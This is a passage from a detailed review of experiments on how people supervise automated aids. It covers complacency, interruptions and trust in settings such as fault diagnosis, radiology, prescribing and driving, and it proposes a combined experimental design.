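| Wrong | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure reduced the errors from 9 in 44 students to 2 in 44. Among the students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen a failure took 97.4% of the steps needed to check them, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap lasted the whole session. All the students had heard the warning that the aid could fail, so experiencing a failure had an effect beyond that of the warning.

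The numbers are so small that the difference would no longer have been statistically significant if two of the nine had noticed the wrong diagnosis. But earlier experiments by the same group point the same way. Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of participants in those experiments followed a wrong diagnosis, and that people who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

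After the early failure, the students' trust in the aid fell sharply, then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking stayed almost complete throughout. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, first reported the experiment and concluded that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. An organisation that used a trust questionnaire to decide when staff needed another reminder would have reminded people who were still checking nearly everything.

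The experiment gives less support to the feedback loop in which each success reduces checking further. The researchers expected more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, but found five errors after 20 and six after 5. Twenty diagnoses may be too few for the loop to matter, or a practice run in which the aid was always right may already have caused most of the reduction in checking. The benefit of an early failure is not clear evidence for the loop either. A student whose aid fails on the first fault has good reason to think it will fail again, so the checking rule also predicts more checking.

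### Looking without seeing

In the first of the two 2012 experiments, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

The difference in pace may be a result of noticing the error rather than the reason for it, since anyone who sees a number that doesn't fit will stop to look again. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, and their answers and clicks fitted three explanations:

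- Six had not taken all the necessary steps.
- Four had taken them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had taken them all and could report the contradictory readings, but followed the aid anyway, and could give no clear reason.

The researchers call the four cases "looking but not seeing." Three of these students said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. They may never have taken in the number, or they may have seen it and then reconstructed their memory from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked, but catching the error may have made the readings memorable.

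Under either explanation, a record of complete checks is weak evidence that anyone examined the contents. These students started and completed their checks but did not see the error, which is the last step in the catch-rate formula. They had opened every reading, so telling them to open more would not have helped.

The unfinished checks also have two possible causes, complacency and interruption by other tasks. While diagnosing faults, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click as fast as possible on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. In the first experiment, students took 21 to 28 seconds on average to identify a fault with the aid's help, so the icon must often have appeared in the middle of a check. Some students the researchers classed as complacent may have meant to finish checking but lost their place.

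### Bagheri and Jamieson's reanalysis

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson also addressed the lack of a standard for the flight simulation. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), they calculated the best way to divide attention among the tasks when one is automated, and assigned a penalty to each participant's departures from it. In their model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the checking rule a lower error rate justifies fewer checks.

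Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable did monitor less efficiently, but that their monitoring became more efficient over time. If the automation's good record had been making them complacent, their monitoring should have become less efficient as that record grew longer. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency was not the reason for the poor monitoring.

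Another explanation is that participants were still learning how to divide their time among three tasks. Someone whose automation seldom fails has few chances to learn that they are checking it at the wrong times. In the 1992 experiment, the constant group's catch rate stayed low while the variable group's climbed, which is compatible with this explanation.

The reanalysis is stronger evidence against the feedback loop than against complacency itself. A person who starts by checking far too little and ends by checking slightly too little has been complacent throughout. A pattern of checking can also lead to high losses because the looks are badly timed, even if there are enough of them. The conclusion also depends on the costs that Bagheri and Jamieson chose, just as the result of the checking rule depends on whose losses it counts.

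The experiments disagree about whether checking gets worse as automation keeps succeeding. Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse with experience, while the Berlin students kept up their necessary checks and those in the reanalysis improved. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. The Berlin students only had to respond to an alarm that told them when to check, whereas Bailey and Scerbo's participants had to keep looking at displays on which almost nothing ever went wrong. The evidence that people miss failures of automation they are supposed to be supervising is stronger than the evidence that every success makes them a little more careless.

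### Experts and practice

Professional pilots make these errors too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. The pilots made more correct decisions with an automated aid than alone when its recommendation was correct, but did worse than alone when it was wrong, mainly because they followed the wrong recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. In a later simulator study by Sarter and colleagues, pilots looked at the indicator showing the flight computer's mode and still made errors about the mode, much as the Berlin students erred after looking at the nitrogen flow.

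Gawron recounts experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers. Students were no less likely to use the system after it had failed. In a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using it the whole time it was failing. These results are evidence about reliance rather than checking, because people may keep using a system they know is faulty if they are too busy to replace it.

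These studies show that expertise doesn't make people immune to complacency, though it may still help. Manzey and colleagues also cite work on pilots in which experts attended more to the relevant cues when something had failed, and people who attended more to those cues made more accurate decisions.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and Bailey and Scerbo's participants became worse monitors with experience. The Berlin students knew their system well enough to pass a test, but up to half of those in each group with an aid still accepted its first wrong diagnosis. All of them had practised only with an aid that gave correct diagnoses. Practice that included a failure worked much better, which suggests that supervisors need experience of the automation's mistakes more than extra hours with it.

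### From the laboratory to the job

Many of the participants were students, who had no career, patient or aircraft at risk, and under the checking rule low stakes justify less checking. Engineering students are a reasonable stand-in for trainee plant operators, and the Berlin group chose a task complex enough to hold their interest. But the group's standard for a complete check of a diagnosis does not establish that such a check was worth the effort to someone paid €70 for the whole study.

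Sessions lasted between half an hour and a few hours, while supervisors at work may use the same system for years. Manzey and colleagues note that they had to compress a process that normally takes months into hours. Their study may therefore miss habits that take a long time to form, and it cannot show whether the benefit of one early failure would last through a year of correct diagnoses.

The automation also failed far more often than most organisations would tolerate. In the 1992 experiment, even the most reliable automation missed a fault every five minutes, and in Berlin at least one diagnosis in about 20 was wrong. Failures were frequent enough to justify frequent checking, so it is hard to argue that participants who missed them were sensibly saving effort. Their misses are a poor guide to how often supervisors would catch failures in a system that fails once in 10,000 cases. Supervisors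 of such a system have much less reason to check, and are very unlikely to see the kind of early failure that made the Berlin students careful.

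## Experiments on interrupted monitoring and review

Experimenters can test directly whether interruptions make people lose their place, as may have happened to some of the Berlin students. They interrupt people at a chosen moment in a task and compare what they do next with uninterrupted work.

### From the alert to the first action

Trafton and Monk, in *Task Interruptions*, divide an interruption into stages. An alert, such as a ringing phone, begins the interruption lag, the time before the person switches tasks, when they can memorize their next step. Their memory of that step decays during the new task. After the resumption lag, the time they take to return to the original task, they may take the right step, repeat a step or skip one.

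Experiments that Trafton and Monk review support this account. People used the interruption lag to rehearse mostly what they would do next, rather than what they had just done, and this helped them resume. The resumption lag grew with the length of the interruption, more steeply between 3 and 13 seconds than between 23 and 58 seconds, as the memory for goals theory predicts. Some earlier studies found no effect of length, but they measured total time or overall errors, which a few slow restarts barely change.

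Rehearsing one's place in a task is harder when the interruption also contains something to remember. Miller (2004), in *Interruption processing in a decision-making task*, had people classify simulated aircraft while messages from teammates interrupted them. Interrupted decisions took longer when participants had to remember the message, though later decisions were unaffected. Participants told to rehearse their place before reading the message took longer than the others, probably because remembering their place and remembering the message interfered with each other. The phone calls that interrupt supervisors often contain information worth remembering, so rehearsal may help less at work than in experiments with meaningless interruptions.

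### Interruptions of a few seconds

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. They had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. Each step was a choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, for example, students reported whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether one was red or yellow. The screen did not indicate which step came next.

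About every six steps, students had to type a few characters into a box that appeared. This took an average of 4.4 seconds for 200 students and 2.8 seconds for the other 100, who had less to type. Students went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time right after the longer interruptions, compared with 1.8% on later steps. For the shorter interruptions, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. These rates depend partly on the instructions, since the researchers asked anyone who scored above 90% in a block to go faster.

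After the longer interruptions, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one, although skipping was more common in uninterrupted work. Unlike the students who filled ships' orders in Trafton and colleagues' experiment, these students got no warning after a wrong step, so they could skip one and continue without knowing it.

Interruptions hardly slowed the students down. Their first step after a longer interruption took 3.04 seconds instead of the usual 2.73, and shorter interruptions caused no measurable delay. A manager who timed how quickly reviewers resumed work would therefore not notice the problem. When students chose the right step, they performed it as accurately as they did without interruptions. In terms of the catch-rate formula, interruptions made students less likely to complete the sequence properly but no worse at judging the items they reached.

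Decay alone cannot explain these errors, because the shorter interruptions took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step primes the next, and that an interruption cuts off this priming by moving attention elsewhere.

Experience with a task may not help people recover from interruptions. In the World Economic Forum's *Stop interupting experts at work, the results could be fatal* (2017), Altmann explained that practised people work faster, so their actions lie closer together in time, which makes it harder to recall where they stopped. Trafton and Monk describe an experiment in which practice at the main task did not make interruptions less disruptive, but practice at resuming it did. If the same is true of reviewers, trainers who want them to cope with interruptions would have to interrupt them during training.

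### Timing and frequency

Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, tested whether the timing of an interruption within a task matters. Fifty-four students planned parts of a weekend trip to Chicago, such as choosing a restaurant. Powers had broken each task into smaller and smaller steps. A coarse breakpoint fell between large steps, for example after a student had recorded everything about one restaurant and before looking up the next. A fine breakpoint fell inside a step, for example after the student had looked at the meal prices but before writing down the average. At one of these points, a message covered the screen until the student closed it.

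Students took 8.60 seconds to resume after an interruption at a fine breakpoint and 3.15 seconds after one at a coarse breakpoint. They also found the work more demanding when interrupted mid-step. But they made about one error per task whether they were interrupted at a fine breakpoint, at a coarse one or not at all, and their total times did not differ significantly. Students who forgot a price could look it up again, which took time but prevented an error.

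The difference in resumption lag probably overstates the effect of timing. After a fine breakpoint, the student still had to work out an average, which takes a few seconds even without an interruption. After a coarse breakpoint, the student next had only to click a link. Powers also subtracted the message time and the resumption lag from the total times, so the extra five seconds could not have shown up in those totals.

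Half the students got one message per task and the other half got three, which made no significant difference to resumption lag, errors or total time. However, students spent less time on the messages as the session went on, perhaps because they had learned that the messages required no action. The later messages may barely have interrupted them. Powers also cites earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, people resumed faster when interrupted every 10 seconds than every 30. In another, people made more errors with three interruptions than with one or two. The null result is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can be interrupted any number of times without harm.

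Chen, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *The moderation effects of task attributes and mental fatigue*, found that the resumption lag was longer when the task was complex and when people were mentally fatigued. In simple, repetitive work, an interruption can help. Trafton and Monk describe people copying odd numbers from a list who were slow on their first step after an interruption, but then worked faster for a while than people who had not been interrupted.

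### Fault diagnosis and dispatch

The tasks so far had little to do with supervision. In the next experiments, people diagnosed faults, watched for changes or read medical images, which supervisors also do. But none of them had to check an automated system's recommendation, so applying the results to such checks is an inference.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Interruptions on the Diagnosis Task Performance*, interrupted people who were diagnosing faults in a simulated nuclear power plant. The interruption was a question about a plant reading, an audio task or an alarm to confirm, and each had a simple and a complex version. With complex interruptions, participants made fewer correct diagnoses and took longer to diagnose the fault and to recover from the interruption. Interruptions that resembled the diagnosis task took up more time than others but did not make the diagnosis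 less accurate.

In this experiment, people lost accuracy as well as time. The experiment compared complex interruptions with simple ones, so it does not show how much harm a simple one does. Pan and colleagues want the findings confirmed with licensed operators in realistic simulators before any control room acts on them. Operators know the plant better than the participants did, but they also face interruptions they cannot refuse, since an alarm may concern the fault they are diagnosing.

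In *Eye Tracking to Evaluate the Effects of Interruptions and Workload* (2021), 41 participants watched a simulated emergency-dispatch display for changes, and a spoken task interrupted them. The researchers varied the workload through the number of vehicles displayed and how often changes occurred. This workload differs from task load because the extra demand came from the monitoring itself, not from other tasks.

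Interruptions made participants worse at the monitoring task, especially under high workload. When workload was high, but not when it was low, participants also scanned more slowly and moved their eyes in shorter jumps just after an interruption than just before it. The lower performance could reflect late detections as well as missed changes, which are hard to separate on a live display. A reviewer can make up for an interruption by spending longer on a document, because the document stays the same. A dispatcher's display changes during the interruption, and more changes may occur in one part of it while the dispatcher slowly scans another.

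### Searching scans

In *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, Williams and Drew (2017) asked students without medical training to look for nodules in chest CT scans, which consist of many stacked images of the lungs. In the first experiment, 26 students each searched 20 scans. In half of the scans, a set of ten arithmetic problems interrupted the search after 30 to 60 seconds and took about 38 seconds to finish.

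Students spent 197 seconds on an interrupted scan, not counting the arithmetic, and 183 seconds on an uninterrupted one. They missed about as many nodules per scan with the interruption (1.82) as without it (1.89). Eye tracking showed that they needed more time because they resumed in the correct quarter of the lung only 23% of the time, no better than chance, and for the next 30 seconds looked more often than usual at places they had already searched.

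The students had lost their place, as memory-for-goals theory predicts, but they made up for it by searching longer, which they could do because the experiment set no time limit. Williams and Drew point out that a radiologist with a fixed time for each case might stop too early and miss something. An interruption could therefore delay a reviewer with plenty of time but cause one with a long queue to miss errors.

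In a second experiment with 27 students, interruptions again lengthened searches without reducing accuracy. Harder arithmetic, which took 66 seconds instead of 41, was no more disruptive than easy arithmetic. This seems to conflict with the control-room result, where complex interruptions were worse. Williams and Drew favour the explanation that interruptions do harm by preventing people from rehearsing their place. If easy arithmetic already prevents this, harder arithmetic would do no further harm. In the control room, a simple task might allow rehearsal that a complex one prevents.

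### Interrupted radiologists

In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, Drew, Williams and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with radiologists and real cases. In the main experiment, 18 radiologists worked through 11 cases, four of which contained findings that radiologists had missed in practice. About three minutes into two of these four cases, the phone rang, and a recorded caller asked for a quick opinion on another patient. The times below exclude the interruption, which lasted 2.2 minutes on average.

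| | Time with a call | Time without a call | Correct with a call | Correct without a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of cases | 11.1 min | 8.8 min | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Second pair of cases | 7.0 min | 7.1 min | 47.1% | 41.1% |

Only the extra time in the first pair was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss of accuracy. The first pair's percentages represent 8 correct readings with a call and 11 without. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would have required roughly 140 readings of each kind.

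One case, a fractured breastbone, suggests how a call might cause a miss. Six of the ten radiologists without a call detected the fracture, but only one of the eight with a call did. Five of those eight never looked at the area around the fracture, compared with two of the ten, as would be expected if some of them had resumed in the wrong place. Drew and colleagues noticed the difference only after looking through the results, and they warn against relying on it. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a difference in detection at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

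Drew and colleagues describe three ways to resume a case. Starting over takes time but gives the radiologist a second look at the images. Carrying on from the remembered stopping point takes no extra time but may leave part of the scan unread. Going back a little way is a compromise. None of the radiologists started over. In the first 30 seconds after the call, they looked less at the images and more at their dictated report, probably to remind themselves what they had covered.

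In a second experiment, a research assistant interrupted 16 other radiologists with a short questionnaire. The interruption did not lengthen their readings, perhaps because it involved no medical images or was shorter than the phone call. The scans contained no critical findings, so the experiment could not show whether the interruption made radiologists miss any.

### Missed findings and false alarms

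Other experiments did find that interruptions made radiologists less accurate. Radiology Business' *Further evidence suggests interruptions to radiology reporting rooms are detrimental* describes one in which Rachel Wynn and colleagues had 23 radiologists read 30 chest X-rays. Ten were normal, ten showed an obvious collapsed lung and ten a subtle one. Interruptions made the radiologists less accurate on the subtle cases but more accurate on the normal ones. Health Imaging's *Chest radiograph interruptions add 2 seconds to readings* reports that the interruptions added only about two seconds to each reading.

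Wynn and colleagues concluded that interruptions made radiologists more inclined to call an X-ray normal, which would explain both the gain and the loss. If 98% of an automated system's outputs are correct, a reviewer who becomes more inclined to approve them may be right more often overall while catching fewer of the errors. An organisation would notice the loss only if it measured accuracy on the faulty outputs separately.

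The shift does not always go that way. Health Imaging's *Interruptions during mammogram reading increase inaccuracies, radiologist burnout* describes a Duke University experiment in which nine breast specialists read 150 mammograms, 25 of which showed subtle cancers. Interruptions made the specialists less accurate and led them to recall more patients for further tests. Recalling a patient is the cautious choice, and a radiologist who has lost track may prefer it. Interrupted reviewers might likewise approve more or reject more, depending on which they think is safer.

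### Forgetting what to look for

Radiologists who search for the same kind of abnormality in scan after scan are unlikely to forget what they are looking for. In *The performance costs of interruption during visual search*, Alonso, Lavelle and Drew (2021) ran one experiment in which the target was different every time and another in which it stayed the same. Participants saw a picture of an object for one second and then looked for it among 150 others. On a tenth of the trials, they had to stop and type a string of random characters.

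Interruptions harmed performance much more when the target kept changing. The interruptions came less than a second into the search, when participants had made almost no progress they could forget, so they more likely forgot the target, which they had only just seen. A reviewer who checks each document against different requirements could similarly forget those requirements when interrupted, and a mark showing where they stopped reading would not remind them what the document was supposed to contain.

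## Experiments that test whether the two failures occur together

Experiments on complacency usually kept people busy but did not vary how often they were interrupted, and most experiments on interruption gave people no automated system to check. A few experiments combine an automated aid with extra work, distraction or interruption. These bear on whether fragmentation reduces checking, whether it changes trust, and whether people who trust a system fragment their own attention.

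Most of these experiments made a competing task harder instead of interrupting people, so their evidence is mainly about task load. It made sense to start with task load because participants in the 1993 study who only had to monitor gauges detected the automation's failures very efficiently.

### Harder work and fewer looks

Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018), in *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, used a flight simulation much like Parasuraman's but without the fuel task. Participants tracked a target by hand while an aid that was right 70% of the time signalled faults in the gauges with a warning light. When the researchers made the tracking harder, participants looked at the gauges less and reported less trust in the aid.

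If supervisors stop checking because they trust a system too much, participants who trusted the aid less should have watched it more. Karpinsky and colleagues reasoned that busy participants saw less of what the aid did and so misjudged it. In their first experiment, a statistical analysis suggested that harder tracking lowered participants' trust in the aid, which in turn led them to look at it less. Their second experiment did not replicate this. The checking rule explains the reduced looking more simply, because it predicts that busy people will look less whatever they think of the aid.

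*Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) added a third task, keeping fuel tanks topped up, and analysed data from 34 students. Harder tracking cut the share of time the students spent looking at the gauges from 13% to 11%, a drop of about 24 seconds in a 20-minute session. The students also responded to real faults half a second more slowly and mishandled 9% of them instead of 6%. Karpinsky and colleagues had found no such loss of performance, perhaps because their participants had one fewer task.

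However, these students did not catch fewer of the aid's errors, and the data favoured "no effect" of harder tracking by about 3.4 to one. All of the aid's errors were false alarms, so a student who ignored the gauges until the red light came on would have missed no faults. Sato's group left out misses because Karpinsky and colleagues had found similar trust and performance with both types of error.

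*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) is more informative here because its automation also missed things. Ninety-six participants supervised automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They caught fewer of the automation's failures when their workload was high and overlooked its misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

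Reliability made little difference to how many failures participants caught. They also looked about equally at all the displays, although under the checking rule they would have looked more often at the one that failed most. The paper's explanation is that people who monitor several automated displays trust or distrust them as a single system. Load reduced the catch rate in this experiment, but reliability had little effect for load to worsen.

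### Trust under load and risk

Karpinsky's participants faced no penalty for doing badly, which might explain why they neglected the gauges. In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) therefore told half of their 40 participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, though nobody was actually made to.

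Participants rated the aid's performance on a scale from 5 to 60. Without the threat, the average rating fell from 46.3 with easy tracking to 42.8 with hard tracking. With the threat, it rose from 45.2 to 48.5. There was fair evidence that tracking difficulty affected the two groups differently, but only weak evidence for either change alone.

Neither the threat nor the harder tracking clearly changed how long participants looked at the gauges or how many errors they made, so we can't conclude from these results that high stakes make busy people complacent. The harder tracking may have been too mild, since participants rated their workload almost the same in both conditions (49.8 and 51.7 on a scale that runs to 126). They did go back to the tracking task a little more often after looking at the gauges.

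The wording of the questionnaire is another problem. Participants had to say, for example, whether the aid's advice "consistently helps me perform well". Someone who is doing badly because the target drifts faster might agree less with that statement even if they think the aid is just as accurate. Students in the 2022 experiment also filled in an older questionnaire about whether the system is dependable and reliable, and load had no clear effect on their answers. Sato and colleagues think the two questionnaires measure different things.

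A single rating can also hide how trust develops during a session. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports evidence that mental load affects some of the ways people revise their trust from one AI-assisted decision to the next, but not others. Busy supervisors would come to trust the AI too much if load mostly weakened their reaction to its failures, and too little if load mostly weakened their reaction to its successes.

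### More frequent messages

In *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking, but not trust*, Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024) had participants track a target, monitor gauges with the help of a 70%-reliable aid and respond to spoken messages. They separately varied task load, by making the tracking easy or hard, and the number of interruptions, by making the messages rare or frequent.

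Harder tracking again lowered trust in the aid and changed how participants divided their attention. Message frequency did not affect trust. Participants responded faster to rare messages than to frequent ones, but only when tracking was easy.

Trust and interruptions may therefore be largely unrelated, and if so, a trust questionnaire would not reveal that supervisors were being called away too often. But the messages were a mild form of interruption. Participants did all three tasks side by side, so a message may have given them one more thing to do without making them stop monitoring, whereas a phone call makes a radiologist put down a scan. Participants may also have checked the aid less even though their trust ratings did not change.

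### Interrupted prescribing

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, come closest to testing over-reliance in combination with real interruptions. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient.

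For three patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one. For the remaining three, it gave no warnings, and the students knew this. Within each set of three, one case was simple (three medicines), one was simple with an interruption, and one was complex (eight medicines). The interruption came while the student was reading the built-in drug reference. Before going on, the student had to find and remember three pieces of information and use them to calculate a dose.

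| Error | Software | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | No warnings | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine | Correct warning | 7.5% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine | Wrong warning | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Left out a safe medicine after a false warning | Wrong warning | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

Wrong warnings greatly increased errors, even though the researchers had told students that the software was occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. Interruptions did not significantly affect any of these errors. Lyell and colleagues suggest that students recovered easily from interruptions because they had plenty of time and could see their half-finished orders on the screen. According to memory for goals theory, visible cues like these help people resume an interrupted task.

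The experiment also could not show whether interruptions discourage people from starting a check, because students were interrupted only if they opened the drug reference. It tested only whether an interruption spoils a check already under way. The researchers left uninterrupted students out of the comparison, which excluded many of those who checked least. That removed 36 of the 120 students when there were no warnings and four when the warnings were wrong.

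The numbers are also too imprecise to rule out a combined effect. Without warnings, the interruption lowered the catch rate from 54.2% to 45.2%, a drop of about a sixth, though chance could explain it. If interruption and over-reliance acted independently, the catch rate with wrong warnings should have fallen by the same fraction, from 20.8% to about 17%. The observed rate was 20.7%, but with 116 students the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 29%.

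Almost every student who got a wrong warning in the interrupted case opened the drug reference, and most still missed the dangerous medicine. They may have looked up only the flagged medicine, which the warning let them do with one click. Some may have stopped searching because they thought they had found the error. The high error rate may therefore result as much from misdirected checking as from a lack of checking.

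### Distracted baggage screening

Phillips and Madhavan, in *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, asked 81 students to look for knives in X-ray images of luggage. Each image appeared for three seconds, and then a 70%-accurate aid indicated whether the bag contained a knife. During one of two blocks of 200 bags, students also counted one of four things, depending on their group: the word "me" in songs, the same word in written text, a particular sound in the songs, or a symbol in the text.

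Distraction affected the groups differently. Students who counted words in songs agreed less often with the aid when it reported a knife (70% of the time, down from 74%), while the other three groups agreed more often. Trust rose in two groups and fell in two. Phillips and Madhavan attribute these differences to how each counting task competed with the search or with reading the aid's messages.

Chance may explain much of the pattern. The groups differed even in the block without distraction, with average trust scores from 46 to 64. The two groups with the lowest scores in that block scored higher when distracted, and the two with the highest scored lower, as tends to happen when scores are partly due to chance. The differences in agreement with the aid also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

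More agreement with the aid would not prove that students had become complacent, because giving its advice more weight is sensible if counting symbols makes someone see the bag less clearly. The three-second limit also removed one way an aid can reduce checking. A model of visual search discussed in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* predicts that screeners with an aid will give up sooner on bags that contain no target, but these students could not decide how long an image stayed on the screen.

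### Wandering minds

People can also break up their own attention, on purpose or without noticing. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* proposed that complacency might link automation to mind wandering, because operators who think a system hardly needs them have attention to spare for other thoughts.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested this idea on 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory. The volunteers watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles and stepped in if it chose the wrong side. In one 50-minute session it chose wrongly at 27 of 67 obstacles, and in the other at only five. About every two minutes, a second screen showed a question about what the volunteers had just been thinking.

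The volunteers trusted the better autopilot more (3.8 out of 5, against 2.9), but their minds did not wander more while they supervised it, and mind wandering was not associated with higher trust. It increased over time, from 30% of answers reporting thoughts unrelated to the task in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. When their minds had wandered, volunteers reported less mental effort, blinked more and had smaller pupils, which Gouraud and colleagues interpret as a loss of contact with the screen.

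On this evidence, mind wandering is closer to the vigilance decrement than to complacency. But the study was small, and its volunteers had to click to acknowledge every manoeuvre, so they could not ignore the autopilot for long. Even the better autopilot made five mistakes in 50 minutes, though none in the first 17. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may take longer to develop than the novices had, and that people's minds may wander because automation makes them feel less in control.

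### Entertained drivers

In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) put 48 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself for half an hour. The drivers had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared beside the road. They also had something tempting to watch, because a tablet on the steering wheel played either variety shows or news.

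The researchers divided the drivers into two groups by their scores on a trust questionnaire. The high-trust group spent more time looking at the videos, braked more slowly and missed more pedestrians. In the first ten minutes, they spent about 27% less time looking at the road ahead, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. By the last ten minutes, the two groups detected pedestrians about equally well.

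This is the best evidence here that trust leads people to divert their own attention, but Zhang and colleagues measured trust rather than assigning it. Drivers who trust automation may be less attentive in general, like the students in Gawron's account whose reliance on automation went with everyday lapses. None of the drivers had used an automated vehicle before, so their trust reflected expectations rather than experience of safe trips. But the researchers randomly assigned the videos, so the finding that variety shows attracted more looks than news is stronger evidence of cause and effect.

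### Why trust ratings, gaze and errors can differ

| Experiment | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpinsky and colleagues, 2018 | Difficulty of tracking | Trust, gaze | Both fell with harder tracking |
| *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, 2019 | Workload, reliability | Failures caught, gaze | Fewer caught under high workload; reliability mattered little |
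| Sato and colleagues, 2019 | Difficulty of tracking, threat | Trust, gaze, errors | Trust rose with difficulty only under threat; gaze and errors changed little |
| Sato and colleagues, 2022 | Difficulty of tracking, priority | Trust, gaze, errors | Harder tracking lowered trust on one of two questionnaires, reduced looks and raised errors on real faults |
| Sato and colleagues, 2024 | Difficulty of tracking, message frequency | Trust, attention, response time | Difficulty lowered trust; message frequency did not |
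| Lyell and colleagues, 2017 | Correctness of warnings, interruption, complexity | Prescribing errors | Wrong warnings did great harm; interruption had no clear effect |
| Phillips and Madhavan | Type of distraction | Trust, agreement with the aid | Rose or fell depending on the distraction |
| Gouraud and colleagues, 2018 | Reliability | Trust, mind wandering | Reliability raised trust but not mind wandering |
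| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Type of video (trust measured) | Gaze, pedestrians detected | High-trust drivers watched more video and detected fewer |

The clearest evidence that people can check an aid less without trusting it more comes from a part of the 2022 experiment that varied the instructions rather than the difficulty. Sato and colleagues told one group to track better than they had in practice, and let the other group track worse. The first group spent 10% of its time looking at the gauges, against 14% for the other, and mishandled 11% of real faults, against 3%. Yet average trust in the aid was almost identical (42.8 and 43.0). A manager who tells reviewers to put speed first could reduce their checking in the same way, and a trust questionnaire would not reveal it.

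A system's reliability can also affect how well people monitor it even when their trust has little effect. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people monitored an aid that was right 90% of the time less well than one that was right half the time, but their trust had little impact. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that the trust ratings of 17 US Army aviators did not predict how much they used automation, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high. Bailey and Scerbo, however, found poorer monitoring where trust was higher, so the relationship seems to depend on the task.

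Gaze is a better guide to checking than trust is, but it does not show whether people catch errors. The share of time someone spends looking at a display does not show whether they looked at the right moment or took in what was there. People can also notice a red light out of the corner of an eye, so they may look at a panel less and still respond to every alarm. But when the aid misses a fault, no light comes on, and the supervisor can find it only by looking at the right gauge while the fault lasts. Looking less could therefore be harmless with an aid that only gives false alarms but very harmful with one that misses faults.

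### What a full two-by-two test would need

None of these experiments varied both a system's past record and how often people were interrupted while checking it. Lyell and colleagues varied whether each warning was correct, but every student saw as many wrong warnings as correct ones, so the software never built up a good record. Cao (2026), in *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, has registered a trial that crosses task difficulty with the correctness of an AI's recommendation. The trial can show whether harder problems make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but it does not test the effects of interruptions or a long record of correct advice.

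A full test would have four groups. Half of the participants would first work with a system that made no errors, and the other half with one that made several. The researchers would then tell everyone the true error rate and have them review the same outputs, some of which would contain errors. Without the error rate, participants who had seen no errors would have good reason to check less, and the researchers could not call them complacent.

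Half of each group would be interrupted during the review by a task that hid the work from view. The other half would do the same task before or after the review, so that both halves did the same amount of work and differed only in whether they were interrupted. The interruptions would have to come at random times, whether or not a participant was checking the work. If they came only during checks, as in the prescribing experiment, participants who checked more would also be interrupted more.

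The errors should include things the system failed to flag, since false alarms attract attention. The researchers would also need to record which checks participants started and which they finished. They could then see whether interruptions reduced the share of errors caught by the same fraction when the system had a good record as when it had a poor one, and at which step any difference arose.

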